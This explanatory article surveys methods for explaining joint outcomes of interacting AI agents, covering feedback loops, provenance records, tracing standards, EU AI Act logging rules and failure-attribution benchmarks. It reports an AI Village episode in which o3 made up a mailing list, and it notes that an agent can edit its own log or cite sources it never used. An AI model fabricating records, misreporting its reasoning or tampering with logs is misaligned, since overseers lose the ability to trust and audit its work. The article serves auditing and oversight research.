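# Methods for explaining the system-level behavior of interacting AI agents and algorithms

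## What explaining a joint outcome of many agents means

Automated programs increasingly interact. Trading rules respond to other trading rules, and AI systems hand parts of a job to other AI systems. Sometimes this leads to a result that no single program produced and nobody wanted, such as a market crash, an outage or a report with a factual error. Methods for explaining such results come from several fields, including software debugging, game theory and statistics. They all have to deal with the possibility that the cause lies in how the programs combine, a difficulty that does not arise when one program runs alone.

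A case from 2011 is simple enough to follow in full. Michael Eisen, a biologist, found two new copies of an out-of-print book on fly development for sale on Amazon, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Both prices rose daily until one peaked at $23,698,655.93. Eisen worked out why from the prices alone and explained it in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which is now in the AI Incident Database. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

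Each seller's rule produces a stable price when the rival's price is fixed. If the rival stays at $40, profnath's rule settles at $39.93 and bordeebook's at $50.82. When the two rules respond to each other, each daily round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds. Prices grow without limit whenever the product of the two factors exceeds 1, and that product can't be determined from either rule alone.

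### The basic terms

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides and acts with some independence. Agents range from a one-line pricing rule to a system that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again.

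Some researchers require agents to have more independence than a pricing rule has. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that trading algorithms do not form a society of agents, because they rigidly execute strategies that people wrote, and that any society there is one of trading firms. That view may be right for deciding who is responsible for a crash, but it helps less with explaining one. The book's price rose because of how two rigid rules interacted, and it seems safe to say that neither seller had designed that interaction.

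Some agents learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what they observe. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn their policies together from rewards in a shared environment. These policies are often neural networks, which a person cannot understand just by reading them.

A system-level outcome is a result that depends on the combined actions of several agents. Many of the outcomes that researchers try to explain arise in LLM multi-agent systems or agent-based simulations. In an LLM multi-agent system, several LLM agents pass messages and share a task or an environment. For example, one agent might plan while others search the web and write. An agent-based simulation is a computer model that simulates many individual agents to produce aggregate patterns, such as a price history or the course of an epidemic.

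The trace of a run is the recorded sequence of its inputs, messages, tool calls (an agent's requests to other software, such as a search engine) and outputs. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something in the run had been different. One way to check a counterfactual is replay, running the recorded system again from some point with one thing changed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to debug LLM agents. It keeps every step before the suspect one, edits the message or plan at that point, and lets the agents continue from there. Besides the transcript, the trace must hold whatever each agent needs to resume, such as the browsing history of an agent that works on the web.

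### An event, a pattern or a strategy

"Explain what the agents did" can be a request for quite different things, and the evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

People often want to explain a single event, such as why a particular run failed or why a market fell on a particular afternoon. The evidence is the log. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) breaks the question into when the event originated, who drove it and which behaviors contributed. The log may have gaps, or it may be complete and still leave the decisive step hard to pick out. Reid and colleagues (2026) add a harder case, which they call diffuse causation, where the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better record-keeping can't solve this case because there is no decisive step to find.

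Other people want to explain a recurring pattern, such as why a system tends to crash. A tendency is a fact about many runs, so seeing it and explaining it both take repeated runs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 LLM agents play a naming game. At each step the program draws two agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five games, and its instructions never mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round. One run is enough to show that a group settles on a letter, but the researchers had to run the game many times to find the more puzzling result, that some letters win far more often than others. People who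 study crashes build simulations largely because nobody can rerun a real stock market.

An explanation can also describe the team's strategy. *MACIE* (2025), a framework for teams trained by reinforcement learning, sets out to explain how agents achieve intelligent behavior collectively, as well as what each one contributes. Logs help identify a strategy, but they cover only the situations that came up. Suppose a warehouse robot always pauses at a doorway before its partner comes through. The rules "wait for the partner" and "wait three seconds" produce the same log until the partner is late. To tell the rules apart, an investigator needs access to the agents, either to read their policies or to test them in situations the investigator chooses.

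It is easy to answer the wrong one of these questions. The fact that a market is prone to crashes does not explain why it crashed on Thursday, and fixing whatever triggered that crash may leave the market just as prone to crashes.

### Why examining each agent alone can miss the answer

Much current practice is set up to explain a group of agents by examining its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers developed their explanation tools mainly for single, static models. Such a tool may identify the words in a prompt that swayed an agent's answer. In a multi-agent system, another agent may have written those words, and the explanation would also need to cover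 why it wrote them.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that safe agents do not guarantee a safe collection of agents. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, likewise holds that bad system-level outcomes can arise when each agent behaves as intended. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues gives an invented, everyday example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request on accurately. The booking agent, finding no departure city, assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true. The contractor ends up with a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The error occurred in the handoff, where the chatbot left out a detail that the booking agent needed and the booking agent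 guessed it without asking.

The naming game gives stronger evidence that interaction matters. In a version with only two names, agents with empty memories showed no significant preference between them, yet the groups came to favor one. Ashery and colleagues traced the change to the agents' third game. With the names M and Q, an agent that remembered playing M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.848. When the two letters were swapped throughout that memory, the agent chose Q with probability 0.451. The two probabilities would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike.

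So in one sense the bias was already in the agents, in how they react to particular histories. Testing an agent with no history doesn't reveal it, and testing every history is impossible in practice. With ten letters, a single game can go 100 ways, so a memory of five games has ten billion possible contents. The interaction determines which of them occur. Individual agents can also be biased without any history, and in the ten-letter game two of the four models were already skewed at their first choice. Lee and colleagues rely partly on this experiment when they conclude that collective behavior cannot be reliably inferred from individual agents. That seems right for tests of isolated agents, but it doesn't mean that the agents' internal workings are irrelevant.

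Feedback is a kind of interaction in which a system's output returns as part of its input, and can grow or shrink on each pass. The two booksellers formed a feedback loop, and so, on a far larger scale, did some of the trading algorithms in the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Hammond and colleagues stress that such loops can run faster than the people supervising them can react. The trigger can also be tiny, which complicates explanation. Explaining the price of the fly book doesn't require finding the first odd price, because almost any starting price would have led to the same outcome.

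Agents can also affect one another through a shared environment, without exchanging messages. The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and shared files. In 2025, four of them were organizing an event. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, while people in the chat repeatedly told them that it had never existed. o3's invention alone does not explain the lost time, because o3 often makes things up and most of its inventions do not cause such long delays. The file gave this one a lasting form that any agent could find and take as proof that the list existed. An investigator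 who read only the messages would miss the file's role in the delay.

### A three-agent example

Redundancy, meaning that one agent can cover for another, is another reason why tests of single agents mislead. A small system makes it exact. Two retrieval agents, A and B, each look up the same fact, say the year in which a bridge opened. A writer, C, takes what they found and produces a report. The report is right if C works and at least one of A and B is right:

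success = C AND (A OR B)

An agent has the value 1 if it does its part correctly and 0 if it does not. Of the eight possible combinations, three give a correct report: all three agents succeed, only B fails, or only A fails. The formula assumes that a working C picks the right answer when A and B disagree. Real writing agents will not always do so, and in this system a wrong pick counts as a failure of C.

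Now suppose that, tested alone, A and B are each right 90% of the time and C is right 95% of the time. If A and B fail independently, both are wrong in 1% of runs, and the report is right about 94% of the time (0.95 × 0.99). If they always fail on the same questions, the second lookup adds nothing, and the report is right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90). The individual scores are the same in both cases, because no test of A or B alone can measure whether their errors coincide.

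Errors tend to coincide when agents share a model or similar training. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Matching errors are worse for C because they look like confirmation, whereas two different years would have shown C that at least one was wrong.

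Redundancy also makes the results of switching agents off hard to interpret. When all three agents work, removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other does its job, but removing both makes the report fail. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, were invented to answer questions like how much credit each agent should get.

### Three tests for an explanation

People can explain a joint outcome in many ways, so it helps to set criteria for a good explanation in advance. It should match the record, predict what an intervention would change, and be something a person can use. The first and third criteria have counterparts in general guidance on AI from NIST (2021), the US standards institute, which asks that explanations correctly reflect the process that generated an output and that individual users can understand them.

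Eisen's account of the two pricing rules closely matches the record, since the same multipliers kept reappearing for a week. It also passed an intervention test that arose by luck when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 on April 19. The account implies that bordeebook would then move to 1.27059 times that price, and bordeebook did, at $134.97.

Eisen also theorized that bordeebook did not own the book and charged more so that it could buy profnath's copy if an order came in. The prices are consistent with this theory, but equally consistent with the idea that some buyers will pay extra for a seller with better ratings. The price record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, though placing an order with bordeebook might have helped. Explanations of LLM agents based only on logs have much the same limitation, which is why Ma and colleagues call them untested hypotheses.

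More than one explanation of the same outcome can pass the intervention test. In one run of the three-agent system, A and B are both wrong and C works. The explanation "the report failed because A was wrong" matches the record and correctly predicts that fixing A would fix the report. The same is true if B replaces A in the explanation. Ma and colleagues found this in real agent systems, where any of several edits could make the same failed run succeed. The evidence therefore does not determine which single cause to report for such a failure.

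The most accurate account of a run is the full trace, but it may be far too long for anyone to take in. Finding out whether people can use an explanation requires watching them try. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool that lets developers rewind a run and edit its messages, and a two-part study of it. Six people first diagnosed two failed runs each. Eight others then got a list of the agents' errors and tried to steer the agents to the right output. A study this small can show how people work with a tool, but it can't measure how much the tool helps. Reid and colleagues (2026) propose a check that an organization could run routinely, in which reviewers get a finished job and try to reconstruct what happened and why. The check measures their accuracy and speed as well as their confidence. Accuracy must be measured because a neat story can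 make reviewers confident in a wrong explanation.

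## Recording where information came from and which agents handled it

Reviewers can catch a neat but wrong explanation only if they have records to check it against, and a finished text often carries little sign of where it came from. The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives an example. In September 2008, Google News promoted an undated, six-year-old article about the near-bankruptcy of United Airlines. Readers took it for fresh news, and the share price of the airline's parent company collapsed before the mistake came out.

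Provenance is a record of the sources, steps and agents that a piece of information came from. Agents need it for much the same reason those readers did. In the three-agent example, when the writer C receives a year from A, C can't tell from the year alone whether A read it in an archive or made it up.

### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general format for provenance that many later systems build on. *PROV-DM* describes what happened using three types of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity, such as a search, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This sense of "agent" is broader than the usual one in AI because it includes people and companies.

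Suppose that A reads page 1, B reads page 2, and each sends C a note. The PROV record of the run then contains these statements:

- Lookup A used page 1, and note A was generated by lookup A.
- Lookup B used page 2, and note B was generated by lookup B.
- Writing used note A and note B, and the report was generated by writing.
- Lookup A was associated with agent A, lookup B with agent B, and writing with agent C.

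Together the statements form a graph. An investigator who doubts the year in the report can trace it back through the writing step to the two notes and the two pages. The investigator can also work forward from page 1 to find everything that an error on that page could have affected. PROV also has a relation called "acted on behalf of", which can record that C was working for a particular company.

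The relation "was derived from" needs more care because it links one entity directly to another and implies that the earlier one affected the later one. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. PROV doesn't specify how to determine whether a derivation holds. Software can log that C opened both notes, but that log doesn't establish that the report was derived from note B.

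### Where-, why- and how-provenance

Database researchers have studied an easier version of this problem, in which a known query turns stored rows into an answer. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for an item in the answer. Its where-provenance is the location the query copied it from. Its why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on its being in the answer. If C copies the year from note A, the year's where-provenance is that spot in note A, but its why-provenance can also include note B.

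Let a, b and c stand for the contributions of the three agents. The simplest kind of why-provenance is a plain set, which for the report is {a, b, c}. This set doesn't show that the report could do without a or without b. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example in which two answers to a query both have the set {r, s}, where r and s are stored rows. Yet the query could produce the first answer from s alone and the second from r alone. If r turned out to be unreliable, only the first answer would still be supported.

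Their solution, how-provenance, labels each answer with a polynomial. The polynomial adds the labels of sources that are alternatives, as when a query merges two tables, and multiplies the labels of sources that the query needs jointly, as when it joins a row from one table to a row from another. The two answers above get the polynomials 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. The first means that the query can produce the answer in three ways, two that use row s twice and one that uses r and s together.

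For the bridge report, suppose that both notes give the same year. Merging them produces a single year with the label a + b. The report also needs C's work, so the label gets multiplied by c:

c · (a + b) = a·c + b·c

Each term on the right is a set of contributions sufficient to produce the report. Setting a to 0, to represent a failure by A, leaves b·c, so the report can still be produced. Setting both a and b to 0 leaves no terms, so it cannot be produced. If the notes disagree, the merge produces two different years, one labelled a and the other b.

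Green and colleagues proved that one polynomial can serve for several calculations, depending on what replaces its letters and its two operations. It becomes the success formula from the three-agent example when the letters are true or false, addition is OR, and multiplication is AND. With ordinary arithmetic and a 1 for each letter, it gives the number of ways to produce the report, which is two. Putting in probabilities directly does not work, since 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.9) is 1.71, which exceeds 1 because the sum double-counts the runs in which A and B are both right. The correct method combines the events first and then computes the probability.

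All of this requires knowing the query. When C is a language model, neither the model nor the PROV graph provides a formula for how C combines the notes. C might need only one note, either a or b, which gives c·(a + b), or it might write nothing unless both agree, which gives a·b·c. A successful run produces the same graph in both cases because C used both notes. So for an LLM system the polynomial is a hypothesis, which can be tested by removing a note and running C again.

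### Capturing what agents do

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds such terms for scientific workflows in which AI agents work alongside ordinary programs. Some agent software already logs prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow, which makes it hard to trace what data a response later affected.

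PROV-AGENT represents tool calls and model calls as activities. A model call uses a prompt and a model, and the record includes the model's name, provider and settings. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. If a tool relied on a model call, a "was informed by" link connects the two.

Capturing all this takes little extra code. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the connection to the language model records prompts and responses. But a model call that bypasses the wrapper may leave no record of its prompt.

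The records then have to reach a database without slowing the main computation. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that holds the records in memory and sends them in batches to a central hub. Another service then converts them to an extended PROV format and stores them. A sample record from a chemistry workflow lists the molecular fragments and energies that a calculation used, the bond energy it generated, its start and end times, and the name of the machine it ran on.

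Users can question the database in plain English. A language model translates each question into a database query using a summary of the available fields, because the full records would soon exceed the amount of text a model can take in. In tests with LLaMA, GPT, Gemini and Claude models, this approach gave accurate answers when the prompts were good enough. This accuracy applies only to reading the records, since a query cannot find a link that nobody recorded.

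The test case for PROV-AGENT was a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer. A supercomputer runs a physics model and scores the possible settings for the next layer, and an agent that calls GPT-4o in the cloud chooses among them. Each choice affects the next, so one bad choice could spoil many layers. If the decision at layer 2 is surprising, a query can retrieve the prompt and response behind it. Other queries can trace the decision back to the sensor data or forward to later decisions.

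This evaluation shows that a single graph can span the printer, the supercomputer and the cloud, and can answer such questions. It used a workflow that imitates the planned one because the live link from the sensors was unfinished. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and they do not report how much the recording slows the work or how often a query finds the true source of an error. The forward query also provides limited information because every decision uses the one before it. In a print of 1,000 layers, a query from layer 2 returns all 998 later decisions, whether or not the mistake at layer 2 affected them.

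### Tracing standards for agents

Software engineers have long used distributed tracing to follow a request through many services. Each piece of work produces a span, a record with a name, start and end times, and the identity of the span that called it. All the spans for one request share an identifier, so software can assemble them into a tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes these records, now has conventions for AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or workflow, and executing a tool. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent record each handoff and that each agent record its own work under its own name. An agent without a name shows up as "Unknown", which makes it hard to tell which agent did what.

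The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Among other changes, the maintainers renamed the field for the model's provider, reworked how traces store chat history and added a span for retrieval. They changed the chat format partly because recording every message as a separate event had filled long conversations with entries that were hard to search. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, where their status is still "Development" according to TrueFoundry, another software vendor. An investigator comparing runs from different months may need to check that the same field name means the same thing in both.

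A trace tree also differs from a PROV graph in that it records calls rather than the flow of information. Suppose that a coordinating program calls A, then B, then C. The tree's structure shows three separate calls under the coordinator, but not that A's note went to C. To find that out, an investigator has to look at the message contents, which the operator may have left out to save space or protect privacy. Fuller traces make it easier to find the step where a run failed, but they take more space to store and expose more private data.

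### What happened and what supports the result

Even a complete record of the messages does not establish whether the report is well founded. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate what happened from how well claims are supported by describing two views of a run. The execution graph covers events, such as which step used which input and what triggered that step. The evidence view covers which items support or contradict a claim, and which text came from which other text.

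Suppose note A gives 1932 and quotes an archive, note B gives 1923 with no source, and agent C writes 1932 in its report. The execution graph shows that C used both notes in the same way, while the evidence view shows that note A supports the report and note B contradicts it. Neither can replace the other, because quite different runs can have the same evidence behind them, and an item can influence a decision without justifying it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a false item in an agent's memory causes an action but supports nothing.

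Explaining why an agent acted requires finding that false memory, but anyone deciding whether to trust the result needs to know that the memory supports nothing. Mixing the two kinds of link can mislead, particularly when researchers then use support links to divide credit among agents with Shapley values.

The links also differ in reliability. The software can log directly that C opened note B, but a person or another model has to judge whether the note supports the claim. Wang and colleagues regard an agent's own citations as the weakest kind of link, since an agent can cite a passage it never used. An agent's stated reasoning has the same problem. One of the PROV-AGENT queries is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's written response, and the actual computation may have depended on something else.

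### Recorded access and actual use

The most serious problem with lineage in LLM systems is that it is easy to record what a model had access to but hard to record what influenced its output. A language model receives its whole context at once, often including the entire conversation so far, and may have used any part of it. A careful log therefore lists everything in the context as an input. As in W3C's example of unused paint, some listed inputs may not have contributed to the result, but here that may be true of most of them.

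The number of irrelevant items in the log grows with each step. If every step takes in 20 items, an output has up to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 candidate ancestors three steps back, or fewer if the steps share inputs. If only two inputs mattered at each step, at most eight of those candidates are true ancestors. Even with a complete and correct log, an investigator would still have nearly 8,000 items to rule out.

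Looking for matching text can shorten the list. This works when C copies a distinctive sentence from note A, but not when C paraphrases it. If note A says that the bridge opened in 1932 and C writes that it dates from the early thirties, the two share almost no words. A match can also be a coincidence, since 1932 may appear in many documents that C never relied on. Another model can judge whether one text restates another, but its judgment may be wrong.

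An agent's recorded inputs also may not include everything that influenced its output. If C is a language model, it may have learned the year a famous bridge opened from its training data. If it writes that year without using either note, the log will list both notes, which had no effect, and omit the training data, which did.

Wang and colleagues conclude that investigators always have to infer dependence. To establish it, they need an experiment, such as removing an input and replaying the step, or a method that tracks how information flows through the system. The same is true of responsibility, because a log showing that an agent sent a message doesn't establish that the outcome would have been different without that message.

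### Missing and altered records

The record of where information came from often ends at an agent's memory. An agent may save a note on Monday and act on it on Friday, in what the software treats as a separate run. Unless the note's history is stored with it, Friday's record shows only that the note came from memory. Overwriting notes makes them even harder to trace. Wang and colleagues point out that the software can log which version of a memory replaced which only if the memory store tracks versions.

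The log misses some channels entirely, such as a web page or database that one agent changes and another reads, or the shared file in the AI Village case. Records are also incomplete when one company's agent calls another's, because each company usually holds only its own side of the exchange. To join the two records, the companies have to pass along a shared identifier and agree to share their logs.

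The records that do exist may have been altered. An agent with permission to write to the folder that holds its log can edit the log, and so can the operator, who may have more reason to. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by adding to each record a short code computed from that record and the previous code. If someone later changes a record, it no longer matches the codes that follow. The operator could still recompute the whole chain unless an outsider keeps a copy of the latest code, and the codes can't be used to detect events that were never logged. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found none that reported even this much protection, so anyone relying on a trace has to trust whoever holds it.

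### The legal duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, for example in hiring or as part of a medical device, not on how many agents it has.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

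Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. However, for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the copy of the article at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use, the reference database and the people who verified the result. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

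*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Handoffs between agents raise a similar concern because Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to a system's purpose but does not explicitly require a record linking one agent's output to another's input. If agents from three companies pass work along a chain, each company might keep a lawful log without any shared identifier to connect it to the others.

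## Finding the agent and step that made a run fail

When a team of agents gives a wrong answer, the developer usually has a log and needs to know what to fix. Failure attribution is the task of using that log to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, where that agent's action made the run fail. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 184 failed runs and had three experts label the agent and step in each. The labeling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, partly because the experts had to check whether missing facts were on the websites the agents had used. Because labeling by hand is slow, researchers have tried using language models instead.

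### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step by imagining a correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ in which an agent makes a mistake, and let τ′ be the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes in a run meet this condition, the earliest one counts. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. A mistake isn't the point of no return while another agent still has the job of catching it.

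The earliest-error and point-of-no-return definitions can give different answers when an agent misses a mistake it was supposed to catch. Suppose a research agent invents the year a bridge opened, a writer puts it in a report, and a verifier whose job is to check facts approves the report. Under the earliest-error definition, the research agent is responsible, because the invented year was the first mistake and correcting it would have saved the run. But the verifier could still have sent the report back, so failure became inevitable only when it approved the report. That makes the verifier responsible under the point-of-no-return definition.

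The definitions can disagree even when no agent has the job of checking the others. In the three-agent example, suppose that A looks up the year, then B does, and both get it wrong while C makes no mistake. Correcting either lookup would save the report, so the earliest-error definition picks A. B could still have saved the report after A's mistake, so the point-of-no-return definition picks B. Both agents made the same mistake, and if they had acted in the opposite order, each definition would have picked the other agent.

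Both definitions also rely on assumptions about steps that never happened. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps go well once the mistake is corrected. Chen and colleagues have to decide which continuations are feasible. If anything a language model could write counted as feasible, failure would hardly ever be inevitable before the last step, since some agent might always decide to recheck. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which agent was responsible for a recovery, but that requires knowing each agent's job.

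### Reading the log with a language model

Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, draws on 127 LLM multi-agent systems. In 126 of its 184 runs, a program assembled a team for the specific task, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose agents browse the web and read files while an orchestrator agent plans and assigns the work.

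Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for GPT-4o to read a log. In the simplest, the model receives the whole log and names the agent and step. In step-by-step reading, it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it picks the half of the log it predicts contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats until one step is left. The averages below cover both groups of runs, with and without the correct answer to the task.

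| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best score for agents and the best score for steps come from different methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that picking an agent requires an overview of the run, while picking a step requires finding a detail, which models do poorly in long texts. A model that reads the log one step at a time lacks that overview, because it must decide whether a step is a mistake before seeing its consequences. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 100 steps takes about seven choices, and if each were right 90% of the time, the search would reach the correct step less than half the time.

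All of these step scores are low, and on the longest logs they were close to zero. None of the three methods exceeded 9% on the Magentic-One runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step, without reading the log, is right about 12% of the time on those runs. The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across the Magentic-One runs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the agent most often responsible for failures, which gives a developer a reasonable place to start.

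### Giving the model the agents' inputs

Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the full instructions and messages each agent received. A developer reading such a log may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the log alone.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs, along with the inputs to every step, the agents' prompts and tools, and the code needed to rerun the system. The runs come from Magentic-One, from a program that assembles teams of agents, and from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose modules are treated as separate agents.

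The most accurate method that used only the recorded traces was an agent that could list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer when ready. When it used GPT-4o and was given the correct result of the task, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. These scores fell to 54% and 17% when Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the description of the system. That drop is larger than most differences between methods, so better logging may help a developer more than a better method of analyzing the traces.

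Chen and colleagues also let the agent test its suspicions by running the system again. It proposed up to three candidate steps and described a correct output for each. The software then replayed the run to that point and changed the step's input to steer that step's agent away from the mistake. This raised the scores to 66.7% for identifying the agent and 33.3% for identifying the step, the latter a gain of about seven runs in 220. The test covered only the next three steps, because many of the runs had deeper design problems that one correction might not overcome. It can therefore confirm that a correction helps locally, but confirming that it would have saved the run would require replaying to the end.

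Early mistakes were the hardest to find in the Magentic-One runs. The agent found the right step in 52% of cases where the mistake was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% of cases where it was in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible damage until much later in the run.

### Tracing errors through a dependency graph

Two methods from autumn 2026 try to trace how one step led to another before identifying the cause of a failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first has a model list everything in the log that looks slightly wrong. The model then draws a graph around these items, linking step p to step q only if p came first, q would not have happened without p, and p was enough to bring q about. The model judges the last two conditions from the text and uses the graph to choose the most likely cause.

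DCFA then examines that suspect's neighbors in the graph. A model writes a corrected version of the log. For each step i, the method joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, and a model predicts the final answer that would result. S(i) measures how similar that answer is to the correct one, and the effect of correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i−1)

The search repeatedly moves to the neighboring step with the largest positive effect and stops when no neighbor has a positive effect. A model then makes the final choice among the steps the search found. One weakness is that the later steps in the spliced log were replies to the original, uncorrected messages, so the log may show a conversation that could never have taken place.

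In one run, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in the obscure language Unlambda. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. DCFA selected step 12 because correcting it helped most. Its definition of the step at fault is looser than the one in Who&When, since if no single correction would save the run, DCFA selects the one that would reduce the failure most.

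*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer, and traces backward through the information that step relied on. It then goes forward again, using a model to mark where an error enters and where later agents pass it on, change it or correct it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying something that isn't working. Each search contributes at most two candidates, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

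Without the search for loops, accuracy in finding the step that made a run fail dropped from 50.0% to 33.3% on the shorter Who&When runs. But neither method reruns the agents, so in both cases the claim that a repair would have worked is a model's prediction.

### Comparing the results since 2025

Shortening the log takes less compute. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs, repeated numbers and repeated phrases back through the run to pick out steps. A model then reads those steps in detail, along with a brief overview of the rest. The paper tests this method on Who&When and on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. The table compares its results with the others, and for DCFA it lists the best result among the six models tested.

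| Method and model | Runs | Correct answer supplied | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-navigating agent, GPT-4o | TraceElephant | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same with re-execution | TraceElephant | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1 | Who&When, assembled teams | Yes | not reported | 53.2% |
| DCFA, GPT-5 | Who&When, Magentic-One | Yes | not reported | 24.1% |
| Error-propagation modeling, GPT-4o | Who&When, assembled teams | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
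| Error-propagation modeling, GPT-4o | Who&When, Magentic-One | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Step accuracy on Who&When has roughly tripled since 2025, though long runs remain much harder. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the methods, because they depend heavily on the choice of model. When Luo and colleagues reran DCFA with two newer models, it found the right step in 40.5% and 43.7% of the runs by assembled teams, compared with 53.2% in the table. The accuracy of error-propagation modeling fell from 50.0% to about 40% when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with any of three other models.

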